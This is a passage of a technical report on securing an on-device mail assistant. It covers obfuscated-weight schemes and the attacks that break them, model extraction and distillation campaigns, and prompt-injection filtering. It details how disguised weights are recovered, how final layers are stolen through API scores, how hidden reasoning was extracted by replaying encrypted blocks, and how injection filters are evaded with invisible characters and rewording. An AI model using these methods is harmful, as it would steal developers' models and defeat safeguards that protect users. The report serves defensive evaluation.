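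For example, if W = [[1, 2], [3, 1]] and x = (1, 1), the true answer is (3, 4). P swaps the rows, and D multiplies the new first row by 2 and the new second row by 5.

| Step | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise the weights | TEE | W' = [[6, 2], [5, 10]] |
| Multiply by x | Accelerator | (8, 15) |
| Divide by 2 and 5 | TEE | (4, 3) |
| Swap back | TEE | (3, 4) |

For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the accelerator does about 590,000 multiplications, while the TEE does 768 divisions and some reordering.

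Disguising the weights does not protect them if the TEE sends each layer's corrected output back to the accelerator in readable form as the next layer's input. The phone's owner can then choose inputs and work out the weights from the outputs. In the example, the input (1, 0) gives (1, 3), the first column of W, and (0, 1) gives (2, 1), the second column. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Amulet* that an attacker could solve for a layer's weights in this way.

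The TEE can prevent this by adding a random vector r to the input and removing its effect afterwards:

W(x + r) − Wr = Wx

The same subtraction works with the disguised weights. If r is (2, −1), the accelerator receives (3, 0) instead of (1, 1) and returns (18, 15). The TEE subtracts W'r, which is (10, 0), to get (8, 15), and then undoes the scaling and the swap as before.

Calculating W'r takes as much work as calculating W'x, so the TEE has to do it in advance. It also needs a new r for each input, so it can't safely save work by reusing a few masks. If it uses the same r for two inputs, an observer can subtract one masked input from the other and learn the exact difference between the true inputs.

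### Why nonlinear layers slow the system down

Subtracting the mask afterwards works only for linear operations. If the true value is −1 and the mask adds 3, the accelerator receives 2, which a ReLU leaves unchanged. Subtracting 3 then gives −1, but the ReLU of −1 is 0. Most partitioned designs therefore send the data back to the TEE for every nonlinear operation. The TEE removes the mask, applies the operation, adds a new mask and returns the data to the accelerator.

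These trips can take far longer than the arithmetic. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) timed one of the twelve blocks of BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million weights, under a scheme called ArrowCloak. The block took 923 milliseconds, of which computation on the accelerator took 6, transfers took 390 and correcting the results took 461. The prototype ran Python inside the TEE, so a finished product should be faster. *LoRO* reports an average slowdown of only 1.49 times for its own scheme.

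### Matching disguised rows to a public model

Scaling and reordering leave the direction of each row unchanged. The row (3, 1) became (6, 2), which is twice as long but points the same way. Many companies fine-tune a public model, training it a little further on their own data. This usually changes each row only slightly, so a disguised row still points in nearly the same direction as the public row it came from.

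Suppose the company in the example started from a public model with the rows (1.1, 2) and (3, 0.9). An attacker can compare directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles:

| Disguised row | Similarity to public row (1.1, 2) | Similarity to public row (3, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 2) | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| (5, 10) | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The table shows that the rows were swapped. The attacker can then estimate the factors by assuming that each true row is about as long as its public counterpart. The estimated rows are (1.02, 2.04) and (2.97, 0.99), within about 2% of the true weights. The disguised rows also contain the private result of the fine-tuning, because they point in exactly the same directions as the company's rows. The attacker needs the public model only to order them and estimate their lengths.

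In *Game of Arrows* (2025), Wang, Dong and colleagues showed that five widely used schemes had this weakness. Their attack, ArrowMatch, matches rows by direction, then adjusts their lengths using the protected model's answers to a limited number of queries. The attack requires a public ancestor of the protected model, so a company that trained its phone model from scratch and never published a related model would not be vulnerable to it in this form.

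### The repair and its failure

*Game of Arrows* also proposed a repair, ArrowCloak, which changes the directions. It adds a different amount of one secret vector v to each row before shuffling:

disguised row = p × true row + q × v

The factors p and q differ from row to row, but the TEE needs only one extra product, v times the input, to correct all the outputs of a layer. Wang, Dong and colleagues found that, on an Intel SGX device, ArrowCloak reduced total overhead by a factor of 2.83 compared with running the whole model in the TEE. Against ArrowCloak, the ArrowMatch attack did only about as well as an attacker who has no access to the disguised weights.

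ArrowCloak is weak because it adds a multiple of the same vector, v, to every row. Suppose the true rows are (3, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 4), and v is (0, 0, 1), although ArrowCloak builds v from the model's own rows. Multiplying the first row by 2 and adding 20v gives (6, 2, 24). Multiplying the second by 5 and subtracting 25v gives (5, 10, −5). Neither row still points in its original direction, but an attacker who discovers v can ignore the third number and is left with (6, 2) and (5, 10), as in the earlier example. A row in BERT-Base has 768 numbers, so ignoring one direction loses very little.

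Liu, Ouyang and colleagues built this attack, ArrowRevelio, and describe it in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026). It finds v with singular value decomposition, a standard method for identifying the dominant directions in a set of vectors. A mask strong enough to hide the rows' own directions is likely to stand out in this analysis. ArrowRevelio then removes v, matches all the rows to the public model at once and estimates the remaining factors.

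The attack needs only the disguised weights and the public model, so the attacker doesn't have to query the protected model. In six tests covering text, images and image generation, it matched 99.92 to 100% of the rows correctly. The rebuilt classification models gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39 to 99.54% of test inputs.

*Game of Arrows* had also argued that recovering the weights was as hard as Learning with Errors, the problem of finding a secret from many linear equations that each contain a small random error. Much modern cryptography relies on this problem being hard. Proving the claim requires showing that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. Liu and colleagues point out that the paper instead rewrites ArrowCloak's equation to resemble Learning with Errors, which doesn't show that breaking ArrowCloak is hard.

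They also found that the rewritten equation does not balance, because the argument multiplies every matrix by the same constant to turn decimals into whole numbers. With a constant of 100, 2 × 3 = 6 would become 200 × 300 = 600, but 200 × 300 is 60,000. The matrices are also related to one another, while Learning with Errors requires independent random ones. These mistakes invalidate the security argument but do not by themselves break the scheme, so ArrowRevelio is the more important result.

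An obvious response is to hide the rows with more than one secret vector. Liu and colleagues tried between 64 and 512 vectors on a BERT-Base sentiment classifier. With 512 vectors, the rebuilt model agreed with the original only 48% of the time, down from 95.5% with 64, but the attack still matched 99.98% of the rows. This protection would also defeat the purpose of splitting the model, because correcting for 512 vectors in a 768-by-768 layer takes about 786,000 multiplications in the TEE for each token, more than the 590,000 in the original calculation.

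### Amulet's masks on both sides

Wang, Guan and colleagues write in *SLIM* that schemes with security guarantees are slow because they use the TEE so often, and that the efficient schemes are insecure. Amulet is designed to be both secure and efficient by using the TEE only twice per inference, first to mask the input and then to unmask the final result.

It multiplies each weight matrix by secret random matrices on both sides:

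W' = AWB

Each disguised row is now a mixture of all the true rows. With A = [[1, 1], [1, 2]] and B = [[1, 0], [1, 1]], the earlier W becomes [[7, 3], [11, 4]]. To cancel B, the TEE changes the input from (1, 1) to (1, 0). The accelerator returns (7, 11), and undoing A gives the right answer, (3, 4).

Undoing a full-size A in the TEE would take too long. Amulet therefore builds the inverse of A into the disguised weights of the next layer, so the masks cancel on the accelerator. For a ReLU, Amulet temporarily replaces the mixture with a shuffle. Each true value becomes a block of copies multiplied by random positive numbers, and the accelerator applies the ReLU to these copies and then restores the mixture. Amulet uses related methods for the other nonlinear layers of a transformer.

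Mao and colleagues tested Amulet on a laptop with an Intel SGX processor and an NVIDIA graphics card. Inference took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as on the unprotected graphics card, and about 2.9 times as long for GPT-2 models. The models' top answers did not change. Rounding errors reached 0.017 in the largest GPT-2, but an extra normalisation layer reduced them to below 0.000001. Storage is a bigger problem for some models. ResNet-152, an image classifier, grew from 223 to 677 megabytes.

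The latency figures exclude preparation, which the phone is supposed to do while idle. For the smallest GPT-2, preparation took 4.5 seconds the first time and 0.72 seconds for each later inference, because Amulet needs some new masks every time. The test used GPT-2 to classify sentences, which takes one inference per sentence, but a mail assistant runs the model once for every token it writes. If each run needed new masks, a 200-token reply would require more than two minutes of preparation.

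Mao and colleagues claim that the disguised weights reveal no information about the true ones, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. Their proof assumes that every possible mask is equally likely. But the system draws the numbers in its masks from between −1 and 1, so larger true weights tend to produce larger disguised ones.

A second problem is that the proof treats each layer separately, although the layers share masks. In the attention part of a transformer, Amulet disguises two matrices, V and O, as N⁻¹VS and S⁻¹ON. An attacker who multiplies them cancels S and gets N⁻¹VON. If each matrix were a single number, with V = 3, O = 4, N = 2 and S = 5, the disguised values would be 7.5 and 1.6, and their product would be 12, the same as V times O. For full-size matrices, N still hides the product VO, but N⁻¹VON has the same eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe how a matrix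 stretches space. The two disguised matrices therefore reveal something about the weights.

The nonlinear layers also leak information. A ReLU has to distinguish positive from negative numbers, so the accelerator must hold values with their true signs, even if they are shuffled, and anyone watching it can count the negative ones. Neither leak gives an attacker the weights directly, but both contradict the claim of zero information. An attacker might, for instance, compare the eigenvalues with those of public models to identify the one the company started from. Amulet is harder to analyse than ArrowCloak, but a buyer should not treat it as proven secure.

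### MirageNet's shared parts and decoys

*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) proposes a scheme for convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small grids of weights, called kernels, across them. Before deployment, the scheme creates random kernels, combines them in secret proportions and subtracts the combination from every true kernel. The accelerator receives the resulting kernels, the random kernels and some decoys in shuffled order.

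The accelerator applies all of these to the image. Because convolution is linear, the TEE can combine the results from the random kernels in the secret proportions and add back what is missing. The TEE also masks the input with random noise, as in the formula above. Unlike Amulet, MirageNet has to return to the TEE at every disguised layer.

Zheng and colleagues report no loss of accuracy for four image classifiers. In their tabulated speed tests, the classifier AlexNet processed images at about 72% of the rate of what they call a pure TEE-GPU pipeline. Mao and colleagues compared Amulet with unprotected inference instead, so these results do not establish which design is faster.

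| | Amulet | MirageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Image classifiers, BERT, GPT-2 | Convolutional image classifiers |
| Use of the TEE | Twice per inference | At every disguised layer |
| Accuracy | Top answers unchanged | Unchanged |
| Cost | 2.8–4.8 times normal latency, plus preparation | About 72% of the throughput of a TEE-GPU pipeline |
| Case for security | Proof with questionable assumptions | Tests against existing attacks |

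The evidence for MirageNet's security is weak. In the tests, attackers' copies averaged 0.56 times the accuracy of a black-box copy, which an attacker trains on the protected model's answers without using the disguised weights. But a real attacker could ignore the disguised weights and train a black-box copy instead. A ratio below 1 therefore means that the disguised weights hindered this particular attack, not that the model is safer than one whose weights are completely hidden. The preprint is also unfinished. Its abstract still contains a note to insert the real value for a claimed 16% reduction in overhead, and most of the text calls the system ConvShatter.

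### What the September 2026 study found

The security-boundary study by Zhou, Li and colleagues, published in September 2026, examined seven published schemes, including ArrowCloak and LoRO. All of them disguise weights with some selection from four operations: reordering, scaling, adding a sparse mask that changes only a few weights, and adding a low-rank mask built from a few shared vectors. However a designer combines these operations, the result can be written as:

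W' = (W + S + L)DP

S is the sparse mask, L is the low-rank mask, D scales the columns and P reorders them. The study works with columns instead of rows, which does not affect the argument. Zhou, Li and colleagues call this formula the "security boundary" of the existing schemes because it includes every combination of these four operations as a special case. If an attack works on the general formula, adding more layers of the same operations will not stop it.

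Their attack, Collapse, takes advantage of a common precaution. Many systems regularly replace the secret masks so that an attacker cannot study one disguise for long. But this gives the attacker several disguised copies of the same weights. Collapse needs at least four, and works in three stages:

1. It lines up the columns of different copies. Suppose each low-rank mask uses two secret vectors. If an attacker takes 32 columns from each of two copies and they come from the same 32 true columns, together they contain 36 independent directions: 32 from the model and two from each mask. If one column doesn't match, there are 37. By swapping columns and counting again, the attacker can find every match.
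2. It identifies the directions that belong to the masks and removes the low-rank masks.
3. It matches the remaining columns to the public model, estimates their lengths and repairs the other errors by fine-tuning on no more than 1% as much data as the original training used.

Zhou, Li and colleagues tested Collapse on ten combinations of model and task, using language models of up to 1.5 billion weights and one image model:

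| What the attacker has | Average accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| The true weights | 91.1% |
| Weights disguised by LoRO | 90.6% |
| Weights disguised by ArrowCloak | 90.3% |
| Weights disguised by all four operations | 90.0% |
| Only the public model and the 1% of data | 62.5% |

The disguises therefore gave almost no protection against this attack. Keeping the same masks would not protect ArrowCloak either, because ArrowRevelio needs only one disguised copy. These results apply to models with a known public ancestor. Without one, the first two stages of Collapse could still remove the low-rank masks, but the attacker would need another way to order the columns and find their scales.

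The study also proposes an extended scheme that mixes pairs of columns and pairs of rows. Collapse's average accuracy against it fell to 62.2%, about the same as without the disguised weights, and the time to run a block was similar to ArrowCloak's. But the researchers used the existing attack rather than designing one for the new scheme, and ArrowCloak also looked strong when its designers tested it against the attack it was meant to stop. Results varied, and on one task with a small Qwen model, the attacker's copy still scored 67%, compared with 51% without the disguised weights.

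Zhou, Li and colleagues did not test Amulet or MirageNet, but their analysis gives a strong reason to doubt MirageNet. MirageNet's published algorithm subtracts the same combination from every kernel in a layer, which amounts to a low-rank mask with a single shared vector. Suppose two true kernels are (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the secret combination is (4, −2). The accelerator receives (−3, 4) and (−1, 3). Subtracting the second from the first gives (−2, 1), which is exactly the difference between the true kernels. MirageNet's main disguise therefore belongs to the family that the researchers broke, though an attacker would still have to deal with the decoys and the shuffling, so Collapse might need changes.

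Amulet's masks mix all the rows and columns, which puts it outside that family, so Collapse in its published form should fail against it. The study excludes such dense masks because the TEE would have to do as much work to remove them as the original multiplication took, but Amulet avoids this by cancelling them on the accelerator. The extended scheme is a sparse version of the same two-sided masking, so its result is mildly encouraging for Amulet, though an attack designed for Amulet would probably start from the masks that Amulet's layers share.

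Amulet looks like the better of the two designs for the company's phone model, partly because MirageNet does not support language models. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues instead protect a phone's language model with TrustZone, the TEE in Arm processors, and try to overcome the memory and speed limits that led other designers to split the model. If this works well enough on ordinary phones, the company would not have to give the customer disguised weights that they could analyse.

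## Copying a model through its answers

Trusted execution environments and obfuscation hide the company's weights, but the model still has to answer anyone with a valid account, so a customer can send the assistant thousands of e-mails and keep the replies.

The customer might want the exact weights, a copy that matches the model's outputs, or just a useful imitation. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) says a copy has fidelity if it gives nearly the same output as the original on every input, including its mistakes, and accuracy if it does equally well on a particular kind of task. If the company's assistant always gets the date wrong in replies to Australian customers, a high-fidelity copy will too, but an accurate imitation may not. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls either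 kind of copy a substitute model.

Exact recovery is by far the hardest. According to Carlini and colleagues, earlier high-fidelity attacks worked on small networks with ReLU layers but not on commercial language models, because of the models' size, attention layers and text input. Their own attack recovered one layer.

### Recovering the final layer

A language model's last step is a matrix multiplication. The earlier layers reduce the prompt to a list of d numbers, the hidden vector h, and d is the model's width. The final matrix W has one row for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary, and it turns the hidden vector into a score for every token:

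z = Wh

The model then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens and the hidden vector only a few thousand numbers, so the scores cannot vary independently of one another. For a toy model with v = 4 and d = 2, let W = [[1, 0], [0, 1], [1, 1], [2, −1]]. Three prompts might give these results:

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Scores (visible) |
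|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| C | (2, −1) | (2, −1, 1, 5) |

The scores for C are the scores for B minus the scores for A. Any further prompt would also give some combination of A and B, so the attacker can infer that the width is 2. With a real model, rounding errors blur the pattern, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which ranks the directions in the scores by strength, and looked for a sharp drop. On five of six open models, their estimate was exact or off by one. On GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

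The same scores reveal the matrix. If the attacker writes the scores for A and B side by side as columns, the result is:

[[1, 3], [2, 1], [3, 4], [0, 5]] = WG, where G = [[1, 3], [2, 1]]

The columns of G are the secret hidden vectors, so the attacker knows W only up to an unknown invertible transformation. More queries cannot remove this uncertainty, because a model with the final matrix WG and the hidden vector G⁻¹h would give the same scores (WG × G⁻¹h = Wh). For prompt A, G⁻¹h is (1, 0), and multiplying WG by it gives (1, 2, 3, 0) again.

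Many models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last step. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that the scores then lie on an ellipsoid, and that fitting its shape leaves only rotations and reflections unknown. In the toy case, the attacker would be missing one angle and a possible mirror image instead of four numbers. Carlini and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that the unknowns could be narrowed this far, but they had no efficient method.

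No commercial service they knew of returned all the scores. OpenAI's interface gave log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers raised a few tokens at a time into the visible five, corrected for the amount they had added, and so assembled the full list piece by piece. OpenAI gave them permission to try this on five models and confirmed that all five widths were right:

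| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The final matrix is a small part of a model. If the company's eight-billion-weight model had a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a width of 4,096, the matrix would contain about 525 million weights, or less than 7% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the earlier layers and no immediate practical use for the matrix itself.

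OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One remedy the researchers suggested was to refuse requests that both alter scores and ask for log-probabilities, since the attack costs about ten times as much when the two can't be combined. Their best method without log-probabilities still worked, but it needed 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25. The mail assistant's customers want a finished reply, so they lose nothing if the company withholds scores altogether.

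### Training an imitation

Withholding scores does little against distillation, in which a student model learns from data that a teacher model produces. The customer adjusts the student's weights until its replies resemble the teacher's, and doesn't need to know the teacher's architecture. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the company may have made its phone model this way.

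A student can also learn from the teacher's judgements. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) claims that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Anthropic's Claude models grade answers against a set of criteria, to use the grades as rewards in training.

Recent models generate intermediate reasoning before they answer. Providers often hide this text, partly because it is valuable training data. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal study in which the company trained copies of the same student model on either a teacher model's exact reasoning or what users normally see: final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and tool use. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the student trained on the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests at first. After further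 training, it was ahead only at the largest amount of computation tested and behind at lower amounts. OpenAI concludes that hiding the reasoning can limit the transfer of dangerous skills. The results support a modest version of that claim, because the student trained only on ordinary output was still competitive.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

AI companies reported several large distillation campaigns in 2026. Anthropic published a detailed accusation in February, the same month in which The Decoder relayed a claim by Google about its Gemini models. Reuters (2026) later saw a letter in which Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* followed on 30 September, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* compared it with another Anthropic report from that month.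 All the figures below are the accusers' own:

| Accuser and date | Accused | Accounts | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February | Not named | Not given | Over 100,000 requests in one campaign |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | About 24,000 | Over 16 million exchanges, of which MiniMax over 13 million |
| Anthropic, June | Operators affiliated with Alibaba | Almost 25,000 | Over 28.8 million exchanges, 22 April to 5 June |
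| Anthropic, September | Moonshot AI | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 relayed customer requests in ten days |
| OpenAI, September | People associated with Moonshot AI, for a core cluster | Over 4,000 | 16,000 extraction requests on 24 and 25 July |

Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, with some confirmation from other companies. It says the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These details are specific enough to be credible, but Anthropic has not published the underlying logs. It also uses the findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which would hold back the same competitors.

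OpenAI's attribution is more cautious and is supported by less evidence. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI found related activity across more than 15,000 users but could not tell whether one actor was responsible for all of it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that the company offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. OpenAI also did not disclose how many of the 16,000 requests succeeded.

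Tom's Hardware reports that in July Moonshot denied creating its Kimi K3 model by distillation, while Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, considered it "too early" to judge whether the Chinese developer had used his company's models in this way. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI sided with the companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named the four developers in the table along with StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the core of these developers' strategy. Their list of models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 is hard to accept as written, because it includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's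 models, or they may have merged separate findings.

People also dispute whether the campaigns were wrong. Fortune (2026) presents this as a question of where industry practice begins, and Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that many people accuse the US developers of training on others' data without permission. Anthropic has a stronger complaint about the fraudulent accounts than about the distillation itself, because it does not sell commercial access to Claude in China.

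### Hiding the reasoning

The July campaign against OpenAI targeted the hidden reasoning. OpenAI encrypts this text and gives the encrypted block to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it. As Tom's Hardware explains, some operators moved a block into a different conversation and asked a model there to reveal the contents. OpenAI's own service decrypted the block for the model, so the operators did not need to break the encryption. Independent researchers found similar weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After the three companies acknowledged their report, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks.

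OpenAI has since tied each block to its conversation. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, the interface for GPT-6.2 Astra discards reasoning if someone has changed an earlier message, and older models with weaker safeguards cannot read that reasoning. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse extraction requests and added classifiers that check input and output. In its own tests, attacks on reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the success rate for attacks on reasoning in the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

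Because the attacks adapted to the defences, this is better evidence than a test with a fixed list of prompts. But OpenAI chose the automated attackers, and the test measured only whether they could extract hidden reasoning. The figures don't cover customers who train a student model on the visible answers.

### Rate limits and detection

A rate limit makes a customer who needs many answers wait longer for them. In OWASP's example, an attack needs 10,000 interactions and the service allows one a minute:

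10,000 minutes ÷ 60 = about 167 hours, or seven days

If the attacker divides the work among 100 accounts, each sends 100 queries, and the whole attack takes 100 minutes.

OWASP therefore also recommends a cap on total use. But a cap tight enough to stop the attack would also affect honest customers. If they send the company 100,000 requests a day, an attacker's additional 10,000 could look like an ordinary rise in demand.

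A limit per account would do little against a large operation, judging by Anthropic's figures for the Alibaba campaign. The 28.8 million exchanges averaged about 1,150 per account over 45 days, or 26 a day, while a limit of one a minute allows 1,440 a day. Some accounts were probably much busier than the average. A single account at one exchange a minute would have needed 55 years, so the limit does force an attacker to obtain thousands of accounts, which makes it worth checking who opens them.

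To detect copying, providers have to find what those accounts have in common. Anthropic says that a request for careful data analysis looks harmless on its own, but not when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum use, and to compare findings with cloud platforms and resellers. Attackers respond by mixing their queries with unrelated traffic. According to Anthropic, one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and Just Security writes that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. Banning an account also doesn't recover the answers already collected through it.

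Copying would also be harder to detect if the company used protected hardware to keep customers' mail secret even from its own staff, because finding repeated prompts across many accounts normally requires reading the prompts. The company could run the detector inside the trusted execution environment and release only a warning and an account number, but customers would then have to trust the detector as part of the approved software.

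### Altered answers and watermarks

NSA, CISA and FBI also advise providers to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, to make the data less useful. They acknowledge that the accused companies test answers for such countermeasures. This seems a poor choice for a mail assistant, because a business wrongly suspected would send worse letters to its own clients without knowing why.

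Watermarks do less damage to the answers, but they only help detect copying after it has happened. One method makes the model slightly favour a secret half of its vocabulary, with a different half for each token. In a hypothetical example, ordinary text would use favoured tokens about 500 times in 1,000, give or take 16, and the company's model might use them 600 times. A student model trained on its replies could pick up a weaker preference, say 530 in 1,000. That could still be chance, but at the same rate, 10,000 tokens would include 5,300 favoured ones. The excess over the expected 5,000 would be six times the normal variation, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

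The company would need enough text from the suspected copy to run this test. A thief could weaken the signal by rewording the replies before training or by mixing in data from other models. Zhao and colleagues say that watermarking with altered output, anomaly detection and differential privacy (which adds calculated noise) each have limitations as defences. Even a clear result would show only that the student had learned from watermarked text. The company would still have to establish who collected the replies and whether its terms of use prohibited collecting them.

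## Checking inputs before the model reads them

A prompt injection has to contain hostile text, unlike the ordinary questions a customer can use to copy a model. Prompt input validation checks the input for hostile text before the model processes it.

Ordinary software has validated input for decades. If a booking form asks for a date, the program can check that the month is between 1 and 12 and that the day exists in that month. Programmers can write this rule because they know in advance what every valid date looks like.

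Nobody can write such a rule for e-mail. "Send the signed contract to our new lawyer" is a legitimate command if the customer types it, and an attack if a stranger puts it in a message that the assistant reads. Whether the sentence is hostile depends on who wrote it, what the customer wants and what the assistant can do, so a filter that checks only the text cannot reliably classify it.

### A validation pipeline

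The company could check each incoming e-mail in several steps, starting with those that need the least computation. The program first rejects unexpected file types and limits the length of the text. The length limit keeps enormous messages from tying up the model, but an attack may need only two sentences. Later steps may use a classifier, and many classifiers can read only a few hundred words at once, so the program has to cut a long e-mail into pieces. If each piece has a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, an e-mail in ten pieces has about a 10% chance of causing at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰), assuming that the pieces are independent.

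Next, the program normalises the characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes letters that look the same and characters that are invisible. An attacker can put invisible characters inside a suspicious word so that a search no longer finds it, although the model may still understand it. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) lists this among the proven ways around filters. The program can remove invisible characters and replace look-alikes with standard letters, but it needs exceptions because Persian spelling uses an invisible character and a Russian customer needs Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. The program should also check the text in the form the model will receive, because white-on-white text like the job applicant's becomes ordinary text once software extracts it from the page.

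Pattern rules search for known attack phrases, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions. They are fast and easy to understand, but an attacker can evade them by rewording the phrase. They also flag harmless text that quotes the phrase, such as a security newsletter.

A trained classifier can recognise some reworded attacks. It is usually a small model that has learned from examples labelled as attacks or harmless text, and it gives each new text a score between 0 and 1. The company sets a threshold, and any text that scores above it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms.

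The last and slowest check is a second language model acting as a judge. The program gives it the e-mail and asks whether the text contains an attack. The judge can follow meaning better than a small classifier, but because it also reads the hostile text, an attacker can try to manipulate it as well as the assistant.

The program can then block the e-mail, remove the suspicious part, flag it or pass it on. OWASP recommends choosing the response according to how certain the detection is and how much harm an attack could do. The options range from stopping the system, through running it with fewer functions, to only logging the event. For the mail assistant, flagging seems a better default than blocking. The assistant could still summarise a flagged e-mail but would need the customer's approval to answer it, so after a false alarm the customer would still have the e-mail and would only need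 to click to approve a reply.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the company's filter checks 1,000,000 documents a day, of which 10 contain attacks. It catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents:

| | Documents | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10 | 9 or 10 | 0 or 1 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | About 10,000 | About 990,000 |

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. At 30 seconds per alarm, an employee would need 83 hours to check a day's alarms. If the company blocked every flagged document automatically, it would lose about 10,000 legitimate ones a day. For half of the alarms to be real, the filter would have to flag only about one harmless document in 100,000 while still catching 95% of attacks.

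Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

Real attempts are rarely independent. Sending the same e-mail to the same filter 50 times will probably give the same result each time, which makes the attack less likely to succeed than the formula suggests. But an attacker who changes the wording after each failure may succeed more than 5% of the time on later attempts. Rate limits would slow this down only if the attacker had to experiment on the company's own service, but several widely used classifiers are free to download and test offline.

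### Accuracy and speed in recent tests

The filter in the example is better than any that Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, tested at eBay. They compared two sizes of Meta's classifier Prompt Guard 2, a commercial decision model called Jev, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 acting as a judge, on 47,611 texts:

| Filter | Attacks missed at the default threshold | False alarms at the default threshold | Attacks caught if false alarms are limited to 1% | Average time |
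|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million weights | 90.8% | 14.3% | 0.9% | 46 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million weights | 93.2% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 44 ms |
| Jev | 64.9% | 4.8% | 12.5% | 191 ms |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 17.1% | 13.0% | 8.4% | 3,890 ms |

At the default threshold, both versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged a larger share of the harmless texts than of the attacks. The judge did much better, but it took almost four seconds per text and still flagged about one harmless text in eight.

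*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes between ranking texts by risk and deciding which to block, and the judge does better at ranking. It gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text about 90% of the time. But some harmless texts also receive very high scores, so a threshold strict enough to limit false alarms to 1% catches only 8.4% of attacks.

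These figures do not predict how the filters would perform on the company's mail. Attacks made up 88% of the test, and most came from BIPIA, a collection of instructions hidden in outside content. Nearly all the harmless texts came from another benchmark that includes deliberately difficult examples. Everyday mail would probably cause fewer false alarms.

Lan and colleagues also tested whether a fast classifier could handle the easy cases and send uncertain ones to the judge. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, each classifier had to send the judge over 91.8% of all texts, and the combined system still flagged 41 to 46% of harmless ones. One reason is that the classifiers were often confident when wrong. The larger Prompt Guard 2 gave the attacks it missed an average attack probability of only 1.1%, so most would not have seemed uncertain. The researchers had also set the judge's threshold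 so low that it flagged 98.6% of harmless texts in an earlier calibration test. A better-tuned judge might make this arrangement more practical.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, reports better results for Prompt Guard 2. His figures for indirect injection, the threat to the mail assistant, are:

| Filter | Indirect attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 37.3% | 0.4% |
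| LlamaGuard | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 8% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| Fomin's own classifier | 66.7% | 6.8% |

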